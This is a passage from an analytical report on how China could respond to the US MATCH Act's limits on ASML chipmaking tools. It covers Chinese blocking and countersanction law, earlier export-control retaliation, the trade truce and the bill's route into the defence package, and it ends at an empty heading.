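ASML would not necessarily have broken Order 835 yet, because the ban on compliance in Article 6 appears to depend on a finding by the Justice Ministry. It also would not have broken the blocking rules until the Commerce Ministry issued a blocking order. Order 834 and the unreliable entity list do not directly order companies to keep supplying a customer, but they let officials investigate and penalise ASML for stopping.

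SMIC could also argue that ASML had broken antitrust law, which bars a dominant company from refusing to deal with a customer without a good reason. ASML has no real rival in immersion lithography. The fine can be 1% to 10% of a company's annual sales. If the regulator counted only ASML's sales in China, about €9.5 billion in 2025, the maximum would be around €950 million. ASML would argue that a legal ban justifies the refusal, but a Chinese regulator might not accept that if the ban came from a country where neither company is based.

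#### What SMIC could claim in court

SMIC could sue for breach of contract, but the contract might excuse ASML if export controls prevent it from doing the work, or require arbitration outside China. A claim under Article 12 might avoid both problems because it rests on a statutory right, not the contract. SMIC could ask the court to order ASML to resume the work and pay for the harm, mostly lost production, which could cost far more than the maintenance. Article 14 of Order 835 allows nearly the same claim, though a court might want the Justice Ministry's finding first.

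A lawsuit in the Nanjing Maritime Court suggests how such a case could go. A foreign equipment company withheld a final payment of $11.86 million, citing an order from a third country's government. The Chinese company sued under Article 12, according to Zhong Lun's *Takeaways from the Regulations on Countering Foreign Sanctions*. The equipment company then applied to that government for a licence to pay, and the two sides settled in mediation. Yu and his colleagues, who also work at Zhong Lun, present the case as proof that Chinese companies already have an effective remedy.

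That is true when a foreign government is willing to let the debtor pay. The court in Nanjing did not have to decide what happens if the licence is never granted, which is ASML's problem in this example. A judge in Shanghai could award damages and collect them from ASML's bank accounts, stocks of parts or unpaid bills in China, but could not make Washington issue a licence and probably could not make engineers in the Netherlands repair a machine.

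SMIC might also decide not to sue. It would still want parts and advice for its other machines, and a public fight with its only supplier could make it harder to get that help quietly.

#### What the ministries could order

If SMIC complained to the Commerce Ministry, the ministry could open an investigation under Order 834 and demand ASML's internal records. It could also ask to inspect the company's headquarters in Veldhoven, although the Dutch government could refuse. In the July issue of its journal, CISTEC warned that officials might treat the government's refusal as a lack of cooperation by ASML and quickly find against the company. The text does not rule out that reading, but it would be harsh, since Article 10 expressly lets the foreign government object.

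The standard penalties would serve China poorly in this case. If the ministry banned ASML from trading with China, it would cut off SMIC's remaining supply of parts and end sales of older machines, completing the cutoff that Congress had begun. The ministry could instead impose a narrower penalty or suspend the case while it negotiated.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law allows penalties that would do less harm to China. Officials could freeze the money that Chinese customers owe ASML. They could also freeze ASML's Chinese patents, which would stop the company from selling or licensing them and might make it harder to sue a Chinese firm that copied its parts.

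The Commerce Ministry could issue a blocking order against the MATCH Act, or the Justice Ministry could declare the act unlawful and send ASML's Chinese subsidiary a prohibition order. The subsidiary would be the easier target because it is a Chinese company with staff, property and contracts in China. If it disobeyed, officials could fine it, limit its trade and data transfers, and restrict people from leaving the country. Debevoise finds it unclear whether the exit restrictions under Order 835 would apply to foreigners working in China, but thinks individuals who violate measures under Order 834 could face such restrictions.

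#### Why ASML may be unable to obey both states

Once a prohibition order was in force, ASML's subsidiary would break American law if it serviced the machine and Chinese law if it did not. It could avoid this only if the US Commerce Department reversed its decision on the licence or China's Justice Ministry let it comply with the American rule. Debevoise points out that Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies can apply for the ministry's permission, but foreign companies themselves apparently cannot. By late August 2026, according to CMS, no public case had shown how the ministry would handle an application.

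IO+ reported in October that ASML risked being squeezed between Washington and Beijing. Washington would have more leverage, however. The MATCH Act would take away much of ASML's Chinese business, leaving Beijing with less to threaten, while Washington could cut off American components that ASML needs to build machines for any customer. ASML would therefore probably obey Washington and try to limit the damage in China.

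ASML might try to leave as little evidence as possible that it was complying with the American restrictions. The law firm Debevoise advises companies to revise contract clauses that let them terminate because of foreign sanctions, and to avoid language that sounds discriminatory when they move suppliers out of China. ASML could let a plant's service contracts expire and blame a shortage of parts. But the plant would be on the American list, so few people in Beijing would believe that explanation.

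If the Netherlands adopted the American controls as its own, Order 835 would be difficult to use, because ASML would be obeying its home government and China could hardly say that the Netherlands has no connection with a Dutch company. ASML would still be exposed under Order 834 and the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which require only discrimination and harm, not extraterritorial reach. The Dutch government would also become a target, because Article 14 of Order 834 allows trade restrictions against a state that helps to harm China's supply chains.

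### Vague wording and rare use

Law firms mostly agree that the April orders are too vague to make compliance predictable. Debevoise says several key terms are undefined, and CMS thinks the test for an unlawful measure is deliberately broad to give officials discretion. Sidley, in its *White Collar Defense and Investigations Update* (2026), tells companies to expect closer scrutiny of decisions that affect their supply chains in China.

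Yu and his colleagues say only that it "cannot be ruled out" that officials would treat moving a production line from China to South-East Asia as an interruption of normal transactions, even if a multinational did it to spread its risks and the move had nothing to do with sanctions. The requirement of substantial harm should protect most such moves. Still, a company planning one would have to ask a lawyer, which may be part of the rule's purpose.

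Order 834 also lets officials act against unlawful collection of information about Chinese supply chains. This could make it riskier for a toolmaker to find out what a customer does with its machines, as an American or Dutch licence might require. Debevoise thinks ordinary business enquiries are unlikely to cause trouble, but that companies should word them carefully.

The Justice Ministry's decisions so far have cleared up little of the vagueness. In May and August 2026 it declared parts of two EU subsidy investigations unlawful under Order 835. In the August decision, on the online retailer JD.com, it objected to some of the EU's demands for information from China without specifying which, CMS reports. A supplier that received a questionnaire from Brussels would have to guess whether it could answer. The decision did, however, leave the EU free to continue the investigation. CMS had found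 no public use of the malicious entity list or of prohibition orders by then.

In October 2025, the Commerce Ministry defended its use of the unreliable entity list, saying it had "consistently exercised prudence" and had targeted only a very small number of foreign entities, according to Debevoise. The firm agrees that China has used its older powers relatively rarely, which makes the practical risk hard to judge.

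### Beijing's answer that the rules are defensive

The Justice Ministry says Order 835 differs in nature from Western "long-arm jurisdiction" because it responds to foreign interference rather than starting it. In a Q&A translated by CISTEC, the ministry calls the measures defensive and says many countries have similar orders. The European Union has had one since 1996, when it forbade European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. Analysts in China Daily's *Industrial, supply chain rule enacted* (2026) likewise describe Order 834 as a measured response to disruption by others, not an attempt at decoupling.

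The description is fair about what triggers the main powers in Order 835, which officials can use only after a foreign state has acted. A company has little to fear from these powers unless a foreign government orders it to cut off China. But Article 4 also claims Chinese jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" with China, which Geopolitechs describes as a move beyond defensive blocking. The EU's statute has no equivalent of the malicious entity list, and Article 15 of Order 834 can apply to a company's own commercial decisions even when no foreign government is involved.

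People's Daily Online invoked Order 835 against the MATCH Act on 4 December, but the order would be much easier to use after enactment, because until then the bill does not require ASML to do anything that the Justice Ministry could forbid. The Commerce Ministry could use its export licensing powers before then, because they depend on its own view of China's security.

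## What Beijing could do and how earlier measures worked

Since 2023 China has repeatedly answered Western restrictions on chips and trade with measures of its own. Some halted production at car plants on other continents within weeks, while others did little harm to their targets.

| Western act | Chinese measure | Days between | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, 7 October 2022 | Security review of Micron, 31 March 2023 | 175 | Partial ban; Micron gave up selling server chips in China |
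| Dutch licensing of DUV machines, 30 June 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, 3 July 2023 | 3 | Still in force |
| US controls on tools and memory, 2 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US, 3 December 2024 | 1 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| US controls on tools and memory, 2 December 2024 | Antitrust case against Nvidia, 9 December 2024 | 7 | Preliminary finding against Nvidia, September 2025 |
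| US tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, 4 April 2025 | 2 | Still in force |
| US Affiliates Rule, 29 September 2025 | Wider rare earth controls, 9 October 2025 | 10 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Dutch order on Nexperia, 30 September 2025 | Halt to Nexperia's exports from China, 4 October 2025 | 4 | Eased in November 2025; the company is still divided |

Most of the gaps are so short that Chinese officials had probably drafted the measures earlier and waited for an occasion to use them. The dates don't prove that every measure was retaliation, since China also had other reasons to tighten control over its minerals. The Micron review is the least clear case. Officials opened it nearly six months after the American controls, but on the same day Japan announced its own limits on chipmaking tools.

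### Gallium, germanium and antimony

Chipmakers use gallium in radio and power chips. Germanium goes into optical fibre and infrared lenses, and antimony into ammunition and flame retardants. China refines nearly all the world's gallium and is the largest producer of the other two.

The closest precedent for the MATCH Act is from the summer of 2023, when the Netherlands published rules requiring licences for some of ASML's immersion machines. Three days later, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal that August, but shipments resumed as officials began to grant licences. The Dutch rules took effect on schedule, and the Dutch government extended them to more machines a year later.

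China went further after the Biden administration restricted sales of chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024. The next day, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) banned all dual-use exports to American military users or for military purposes. It also barred sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, such as synthetic diamond, to any American buyer "in principle", and imposed stricter checks on graphite exports to the United States. The ministry threatened legal action against anyone, in any country, who passed these goods on to Americans.

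Prices rose a lot, but the ban caused only part of the increase. Antimony cost about $13,000 a tonne in Europe at the start of 2024. Its price had tripled to nearly $40,000 by the time of the ban, partly because China had started requiring licences for it in September 2024, and reached around $60,000 the following spring. Germanium rose from a little over $1,000 a kilogram at the start of 2023 to almost $5,000 in September 2025.

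American buyers also found ways around the ban. US customs data show imports of more than 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, roughly as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, so a good deal of the oxide probably came from China. The ministry's threat against third-country traders evidently did not stop them.

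Shortly before the ban, the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete halt to Chinese gallium and germanium exports would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 per cent of annual output. The loss would matter much more to makers of military radar and night-vision equipment, who use small amounts and have few substitutes. But Washington did not withdraw the December controls.

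The ban on sales to all American buyers lasted eleven months. China's Ministry of Commerce suspended only the clause on gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials and graphite, from 9 November 2025 to 27 November 2026 (*商务部公告2025年第72号*, 2025). Three days before the suspension was due to end, the ministry extended it to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

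The ban on sales to American military users has stayed in force throughout (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). Other American buyers still need Chinese licences. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, described the latest step as extending the suspension of "US-specific restrictions" while leaving the wider control regime intact (Voice of America, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, in Alaska Native News, 2026).

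### The licences for seven rare earths

Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs on 2 April 2025. Two days later, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) introduced export licensing for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The licensing covers the metals, their oxides and alloys, and some finished materials, including magnets that contain dysprosium or terbium. It applies to exports to every country, not just the United States.

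These materials matter to toolmakers. Small amounts of dysprosium or terbium let a magnet keep its strength when a motor gets hot. Yttrium oxide protects the inside of an etching machine from the plasma that cuts the silicon. The announcement also covers sputtering targets, the blocks of material from which a deposition tool knocks atoms to coat a wafer.

The ministry approved licences so slowly that exports fell sharply even without a ban. Chinese customs recorded exports of 1,238 tonnes of rare earth magnets in May 2025, down 74% from a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago car plant for a week that month, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift model in Japan. The European price of dysprosium roughly tripled to about $850 a kilogram. Buyers in China paid far less, which gave manufacturers a reason to move work there.

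Washington retaliated in late May by restricting sales of chip design software to China. Negotiators met in London in June, and Beijing agreed to speed up its licences. Magnet exports recovered to 3,188 tonnes that month. The United States lifted its software restrictions in early July.

The licences gave Beijing enough leverage to reverse an American technology control that was only a few weeks old, but the 2022 rules on advanced chips and the December 2024 rules on tools stayed in place. Rare earths may also have discouraged new controls, because Washington has tightened its chip rules very little since then, but Trump's wish for a trade deal could explain that just as well.

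China did not suspend these licences, even partially, in November 2025, although The Next Web reported in April that it had. The Ministry of Commerce's official text of the suspension, *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025), lists six announcements from October 2025, and No. 18 is not among them. The law firm Clark Hill's guide to the suspensions, *China Hits “Pause” on Rare-Earth Export Controls*, lists No. 18 as still in force.

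The confusion may have arisen because the White House had said that China would issue general licences, which let an exporter make repeated shipments to an approved customer. Such licences make the controls less burdensome, but Beijing can withdraw them or stop renewing them.

### The wider rare earth controls of October 2025

On 29 September 2025, the US Commerce Department introduced the Affiliates Rule. It extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company in which they own at least half the shares, including thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. Ten days later, China published six announcements. The Commerce Ministry and the customs administration issued four of them jointly, according to CGTN's *Chinese commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on October 9* (2025). These four covered goods such as superhard materials, lithium batteries, graphite for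 battery anodes, rare earth equipment and five more elements.

The remaining two dealt with rare earth technology and with goods made abroad. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) included the 0.1% threshold for Chinese rare earths in foreign goods. It also covered affiliates in which a listed company held at least half the shares, a provision that Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, says mirrors the new American rule. The Chinese thresholds for processors are almost identical to the American ones. Geopolitechs says the same of the chip thresholds in general, but the Chinese rule applies to memory with 256 or more layers, while the American rule starts at 128.

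#### What the rules would have meant for ASML

The announcement covers magnets, sputtering targets, and parts and modules that contain the listed magnets. It also covers finished products that contain such a part if the rare earths make up more than 0.1% of the product's value.

An immersion machine sells for roughly €75 million, so it would reach the threshold if it contained about €75,000 of the listed rare earths. At the European price of May 2025, that sum would buy about 100 kilograms of dysprosium. Magnets usually contain only a few per cent dysprosium, so the machine would need a couple of tonnes of magnets to contain that much. A complete machine might well fall below the threshold. A replacement motor would be much more likely to exceed it, because magnets account for more of its value.

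ASML's suppliers would therefore have faced much of the paperwork. Two of the most important, Zeiss and Trumpf, are in Germany, as Xinhua notes. They would apparently have needed Chinese permits to ship parts that exceeded the threshold to ASML in the Netherlands.

ASML would not have needed a permit to ship a machine to China, since the rules apply only to exports to other places. Beijing could in theory have delayed ASML's sales to Taiwan or the United States without delaying those to China, but a shortage of parts in Veldhoven would have delayed machines for all of ASML's customers.

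#### How the rules ended

Nobody can measure how the controls on foreign-made goods would have affected output, because China suspended them on 7 November, before most were due to start on 1 December. Trump had first threatened an extra 100% tariff. He then met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and Washington agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year.

By that standard, this was Beijing's most effective measure. It got the American rule suspended within about six weeks, before most foreign companies had to apply for a licence. It worked as a threat because the April licences had already shown how quickly shortages could stop factories.

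### Nexperia

Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes simple parts such as diodes and transistors that often cost a few cents each. Cars contain hundreds of them. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was already on the US Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule would have subjected Nexperia to the same restrictions. CSIS says the Dutch government intervened partly because of American pressure over that rule.

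The Dutch economy ministry took power over Nexperia's main decisions on 30 September 2025, and an Amsterdam court suspended its Chinese chief executive soon afterwards. On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. The company made most of its wafers in Europe but sent them to Dongguan, in southern China, where workers cut them into chips and packaged them. The head of Nexperia's Chinese business told Yicai Global that the Dongguan plant had accounted for about 70% of the company's shipments (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*).

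Carmakers had small stocks and could not quickly approve replacement parts. A shortage of very cheap chips led Honda, which was not involved in the dispute, to stop production in Mexico at the end of October and cut it in the United States and Canada. Honda put the cost at about 150 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion.

China began exempting chips for civilian use in November, after the Busan meeting. It took Beijing 46 days to get the Dutch government to suspend its order, which it did on 19 November. But Beijing got only part of what it wanted, because the court's restrictions on Wingtech are still in force.

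The conflict also hurt the Chinese side. Nexperia's European business stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and Wingtech's revenue fell by 94% in the first half of 2026, to 1.5 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). The missing wafers explain only part of that drop, because Wingtech had also sold most of its electronics assembly business and lost control of Nexperia's overseas operations.

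A year later, Nexperia's Chinese and Dutch halves are rivals. The Chinese half has found other wafer suppliers and restarted the Dongguan plant, Yicai Global reported in September. The Dutch company is suing Wingtech for $2 billion, accusing it of building a separate supply chain, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says the order has no effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). Court-appointed officials are now looking for investors. Wingtech says they proposed splitting off the Chinese operations, but the officials deny planning to do so (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

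Beijing stopped Nexperia's exports by closing one plant in China that most of the company's chips had to pass through. It could not easily do the same to ASML, which builds its lithography machines outside China.

### Micron and Nvidia

China restricted what its own companies could buy from Micron and Nvidia. After a seven-week cybersecurity review, officials announced on 21 May 2023 that Micron's products posed a serious security risk and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them.

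Micron told investors that about half its sales to customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong were at risk, equal to a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. In October 2025 Reuters reported that the company would stop supplying server chips to Chinese data centres. Micron could still sell memory for cars and phones. The ban did not persuade Washington to change its policy, but it did China little harm because Samsung, SK Hynix and Chinese companies could supply the same kind of chip.

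China's market regulator began investigating Nvidia on 9 December 2024, a week after the new American controls on chipmaking tools. The regulator was examining whether Nvidia had broken promises it made in 2020 to win approval to buy Mellanox, an Israeli networking company. It announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025, while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid. After the Busan meeting, the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies.

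Nvidia lost far more from a quieter campaign against the H20, an AI processor weakened to comply with American rules. After Washington allowed Nvidia to resume selling the chip in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials questioned the company about hidden ways to control it remotely and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter to October. American licensing rules account for some of the fall, but sales did not recover when Washington relaxed them.

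Even that did not hurt Nvidia much, because its revenue in the October quarter was $57 billion. China probably cared more about creating demand for Huawei's processors than about punishing an American company. The US government had no policy it could reverse to win the sales back.

### Where the trade truce stands

The Busan meeting produced the trade truce. China suspended the six announcements of October 2025 and the ban on metal sales to the United States. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule and halved the 20% tariff it had imposed over the fentanyl trade. Each side also suspended special port fees on the other's ships. China's fees stopped at 1:01 p.m. on 10 November 2025, at the same time as the American suspension, according to a bulletin from Shenzhen's Commerce Bureau.

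In October 2025 China banned dealings with five US-linked subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder, accusing them of helping an American investigation into Chinese shipping. China's Ministry of Commerce (2025), in *Decision on Suspending the Implementation of Countermeasures Against Five U.S.-Related Subsidiaries*, then suspended the ban for a year, citing the American suspension. Hanwha's punishment depended on a US policy that neither the company nor South Korea controlled, and ASML and Tokyo Electron could end up in the same position.

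Most of the suspensions were to end in November 2026, and the two governments extended them only briefly. Xi and Trump met in Washington in September and agreed to extend the tariff truce by two months, according to China Briefing's *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington* (2026). Each government also published a list of about $30 billion in goods on which it would cut tariffs. The lists range from American hair products to Chinese toys, Scripps News reported in *US and China release $60 billion nonsensitive product lists for tariff cuts* (2026), so they don't address the dispute over chips.

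On 9 November, a day before the deadline, China extended the suspension of the October 2025 controls to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, says the ministry gave no further details. The truce ends on the same day, and the suspension of the metals ban runs for another 17 days.

The truce has survived several new disputes. Beijing condemned American tariffs in July 2026 but did not retaliate at the time (Xu, *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs*, 2026). In late November, a week after Trump and Xi met again, Washington proposed duties of 15% to 20% on 14 economies, including 20% on China (The Star, *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit*, 2026).

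Two Chinese government agencies replied by promising "necessary measures", the phrase the Commerce Ministry had used about the MATCH Act (Ma, 2026, *US urged to fully implement consensus reached by two countries’ leaders*). Analysts in The Star's *Could potential US tariffs put the US-China trade truce at risk?* (2026) expect the trade truce to hold if the US tariffs do not exceed 20%.

### Buying Chinese tools

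China is also reducing its need for foreign toolmakers, a slower process that would continue even without the MATCH Act. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were telling chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese companies. No ministry has published the rule. Chipmakers learn of it when they seek approval to build or expand a plant, and they have to use their purchasing tenders to show that they will meet it.

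CSIS says the rule requires fabs to buy half their equipment domestically, but also describes 50% as a target for the end of the decade. Both can be right if the rule covers only new capacity. A plant that opened in 2022 with mostly foreign machines could then keep them, and the domestic share across the industry would rise only as companies build new lines and replace old tools.

Officials reportedly make exceptions where Chinese tools are not good enough, as in lithography. Lam Research, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron therefore lose more sales to the rule than ASML does, because their machines can often be replaced with ones from Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC.

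The Next Web puts the American sales at risk at $18 billion a year. That is too high, because the rule leaves up to half of each new line open to foreign suppliers. Lam, Applied Materials and KLA together sold roughly $20 billion of equipment and services to China in 2025, so $18 billion would be nearly all of their sales there, including parts for machines already in use.

The 50% rule is a weak threat because Beijing would not give it up in a negotiation. American toolmakers expect to lose the sales affected by the rule eventually, whatever Congress does. If anything, the rule weakens their argument against the MATCH Act, since it leaves them less Chinese business to protect.

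### The options as answers to the MATCH Act

| Option | United States | Netherlands and Japan | China's own chipmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | Higher prices, some shortages | Little effect | Almost none |
| Slow down rare earth licences | Serious for carmakers, arms makers and toolmakers | Serious, including for ASML and Tokyo Electron | Small at first, then late machines and parts |
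| Bring back the October 2025 controls | Serious and broad | Serious and broad | Late machines and parts |
| Stop exports from a foreign-owned plant in China | Indirect, through shortages | Severe if other firms depend on the plant | Lost orders and supplies |
| Shut out American chips | Lost sales for Micron and Nvidia | None, or some extra sales | Little, but dearer memory for Chinese chip buyers |
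| Punish ASML or Tokyo Electron directly | Little effect | Severe for the company | Severe |
| Require more Chinese tools | Lost sales for American toolmakers | Worse for Tokyo Electron than for ASML | Lower output from new lines at first |

#### Measures against the United States

The metals ban is the easiest option to use against the United States because it requires no new law and would do almost no harm to Chinese chipmakers. But it did not change American policy in 2024, and American companies have since had time to build stocks and find other supply routes. Bringing it back would show Beijing's anger but do little to change minds in Congress.

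Blocking American chips has become less useful too. Micron has already lost its server business in China, and Nvidia sold almost none of its H20 chips there in late 2025. During a memory shortage, a wider ban on Micron would also make Chinese phone and car makers compete for scarcer chips from Samsung and SK Hynix.

Delaying rare earth licences would be a stronger response. The licensing system is already operating, so the ministry could delay applications from selected buyers without announcing anything, then approve them once it got what it wanted. It could focus on yttrium for etching machines, which would hurt the American toolmakers that have supported tighter rules for their foreign rivals. If the delays spread, carmakers and arms manufacturers would add to the pressure.

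#### Measures against the Netherlands and Japan

CSIS argues that the bill would expose the Netherlands to retaliation because its advanced manufacturers depend on Chinese imports. IO+ reported in October that Beijing might restrict raw materials for both the United States and Europe. China certainly could impose such restrictions, but what it would gain is less clear.

China could threaten to withhold rare earths from the Netherlands if it adopted the American controls, but this would probably not preserve ASML's sales to SMIC. If the Dutch government refused to adopt the controls, the bill would have Washington impose its own on ASML, and SMIC would still lose its machines. The threat could help Beijing only if the Dutch resisted the American rules effectively, for example by persuading Washington to grant more licences.

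A threat before the bill passes makes more sense. Dutch and other European ministers are already lobbying against the bill, and fear of another dispute like Nexperia gives them one more reason to. But China has little need to threaten governments that are doing what it wants, and an open threat could help the bill's sponsors, who say the allies are too dependent on Beijing.

Japan is in a weaker position because its relations with China were already poor. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead Japan to use force. On 6 January 2026 China banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users and to anyone whose use of them would help strengthen Japan's military. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) treats this as the second such measure aimed at one country, after China's ban on exporting certain metals to the United States. Global Times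 reported that in February the ministry put 20 Japanese organisations, including the carmaker Subaru, on a watch list.

The wording about military strength is broad enough to cover a company like Tokyo Electron, whose tools make chips for many kinds of customers. China could therefore punish Japan over the MATCH Act under a rule it already has. Japan could retaliate by restricting exports of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that fabs use in lithography. Japanese companies dominate the supply, and Chinese fabs would struggle to replace the most advanced types.

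#### What Beijing could still bargain for

China's successes in 2025 all involved rules that a government could quickly suspend. Trump could lift the software restrictions and pause the Affiliates Rule, and the Dutch minister could suspend the order on Nexperia. If the MATCH Act became law, officials would have to apply it, so Beijing would gain the most by bargaining before the president signed the bill.

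The law would still leave American officials some discretion over the tool list, export licences and servicing. Beijing could offer faster rare earth licences in return for a shorter tool list or permission to maintain SMIC's older lines. It would probably have until late summer 2027 to reach such a deal.

### What holds Beijing back

China's need for foreign tools rules out punishing ASML, the most direct response, because Chinese chipmakers could lose the machines and parts they still get. Measures against American carmakers or arms manufacturers carry less of this risk, since those companies supply nothing that SMIC needs to run a fab.

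Foreign buyers are also trying to find other suppliers. Japan's experience is the best evidence of how long this takes. China cut off rare earth exports to Japan for about two months in 2010, during a dispute over islands. Japan then paid for new mines and processing abroad, built up stocks and redesigned products. It took more than a decade to reduce China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90% to about 60%.

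The United States has started spending on at least the same scale. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Two months earlier, the Australian company Lynas had produced its first dysprosium in Malaysia. These projects will not replace Chinese supplies quickly. China still refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's newsletter *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

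The minimum price matters because China has often driven out competitors by selling cheaply. A mine guaranteed that minimum can survive this, so each new Chinese restriction helps create rivals that will remain after the restriction ends. Beijing would therefore do best to threaten restrictions often but rarely impose them, although companies and governments will stop believing the threats if it never carries them out. Chinese gallium should be easier to replace than heavy rare earths such as dysprosium, because refineries can recover gallium from the ore they already process for aluminium. China is likely to remain strong in heavy rare earths for years.

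Breaking the truce could also bring back the Affiliates Rule and higher American tariffs, and it would waste a year of negotiations with a president who has been more willing than Congress to relax chip controls. If Beijing thinks Trump might still weaken the MATCH Act or enforce it lightly, it has good reason to wait.

But Beijing would not have to wait long for the truce to end. US presidents usually sign the annual defence bill in December. If the MATCH Act became law as part of that bill, both of China's big suspensions would expire within about a month, on 10 and 27 January. Beijing could then retaliate by not renewing them, without issuing any new order.

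## Whether China has acted on its pledge

By early December 2026 China had apparently not tied any measure to the MATCH Act. It had retaliated against the United States three times since its April statement, but each time it gave a reason other than the bill. In May it forbade compliance with American sanctions on five oil refiners. In June it restricted dealings with dozens of American companies, and in August it responded to a series of measures on telecoms and forced labour.

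### Three ways to read the pledge

The ministry's pledge may have been routine. Chinese spokespeople promise "necessary measures" in many disputes, and Beijing may not have decided on any when the ministry made this pledge. If so, officials would use the same words about unrelated matters, pay no special attention to the bill as it advanced, and retaliate only over other disputes.

The ministry may instead have wanted to stop the bill. A threat works only if its targets know what they stand to lose, so in that case Chinese officials should have become more specific and insistent as the vote approached. They might also have imposed a small measure in advance to show they were serious.

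The ministry may instead have been giving notice of what it would do once the bill became law. If so, Beijing would have good reason to wait until the president signed it, and to act soon afterwards. In the meantime it might prepare new rules or lists of targets.

China has gone seven months without taking a measure in response to the bill. Inaction before enactment would be expected whether the pledge was a routine formula or a sincere notice, so it does not show which of the two it was. The delay does count against reading the pledge as a threat, or at least as a public one.

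### How the bill reached the defence package

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, every year for more than half a century. Members therefore try to attach their own bills to it, as the MATCH Act's sponsors did.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the NDAA by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). That version probably did not include the MATCH Act, since Baumgartner offered the act as an amendment later that month.

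The bill made more progress in the Senate. In mid-July, *Tech* (2026), a news item posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that the "manager's amendment", a package of changes assembled by the senators in charge of the defence bill, would include the MATCH Act and two bills on finished chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China for 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips abroad. American Compass, a conservative think tank, called the Senate's version of the MATCH Act stronger than the one the House committee had approved.

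But Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill (NDAA) on 14 July because of the Iran war and the bill's cost. Three months later, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version passed by the full House with the one passed by the Senate Armed Services Committee, which suggests that the full Senate still had not passed its own.

At that point the MATCH Act may not have been in either text. The manager's amendment would have added it to the Senate committee's version, and in late August American Compass and two other conservative groups were still urging House leaders to accept it in the final bill. However, leaders of the two chambers can include provisions that neither chamber has voted on when they negotiate a final defence bill.

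By late November the Dutch government thought the MATCH Act was likely to be adopted. Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament that the act's link to the defence bill had greatly increased the chance of this happening soon, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). He said his main priority was to get the act removed from the bill.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls in the Senate, backed the three bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills in the defence package, which they were expected to release within days.

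#### What the final text may contain

Faisal writes that allies would have 150 days to match the American rules, and that negotiators had softened the servicing ban into a requirement for American permission. The House committee had already made the servicing change in April, but it had also extended the deadline to 240 days.

The final bill may combine the Senate's deadline with the House's servicing rule, or the 150-day figure may come from the first version of the bill, as it did in much of the earlier coverage. If Trump signed the bill at the end of December, a 150-day deadline would expire around the end of May 2027, about three months before a 240-day one, and Beijing would have less time to bargain.

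#### The White House's position

The administration had taken no public position by mid-July, but by late August it and the technology industry opposed all three bills (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). A similar alliance had succeeded the year before, when Nvidia lobbied with White House backing to have another chip bill removed from the defence package.

It is unclear whether the White House still objects. If it does, and Congress keeps the MATCH Act in the defence bill, Trump would have to veto the whole bill to stop it. He vetoed a defence bill in December 2020 for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode him. He could more easily sign the bill and enforce the controls lightly.

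### What Chinese officials said as the bill advanced

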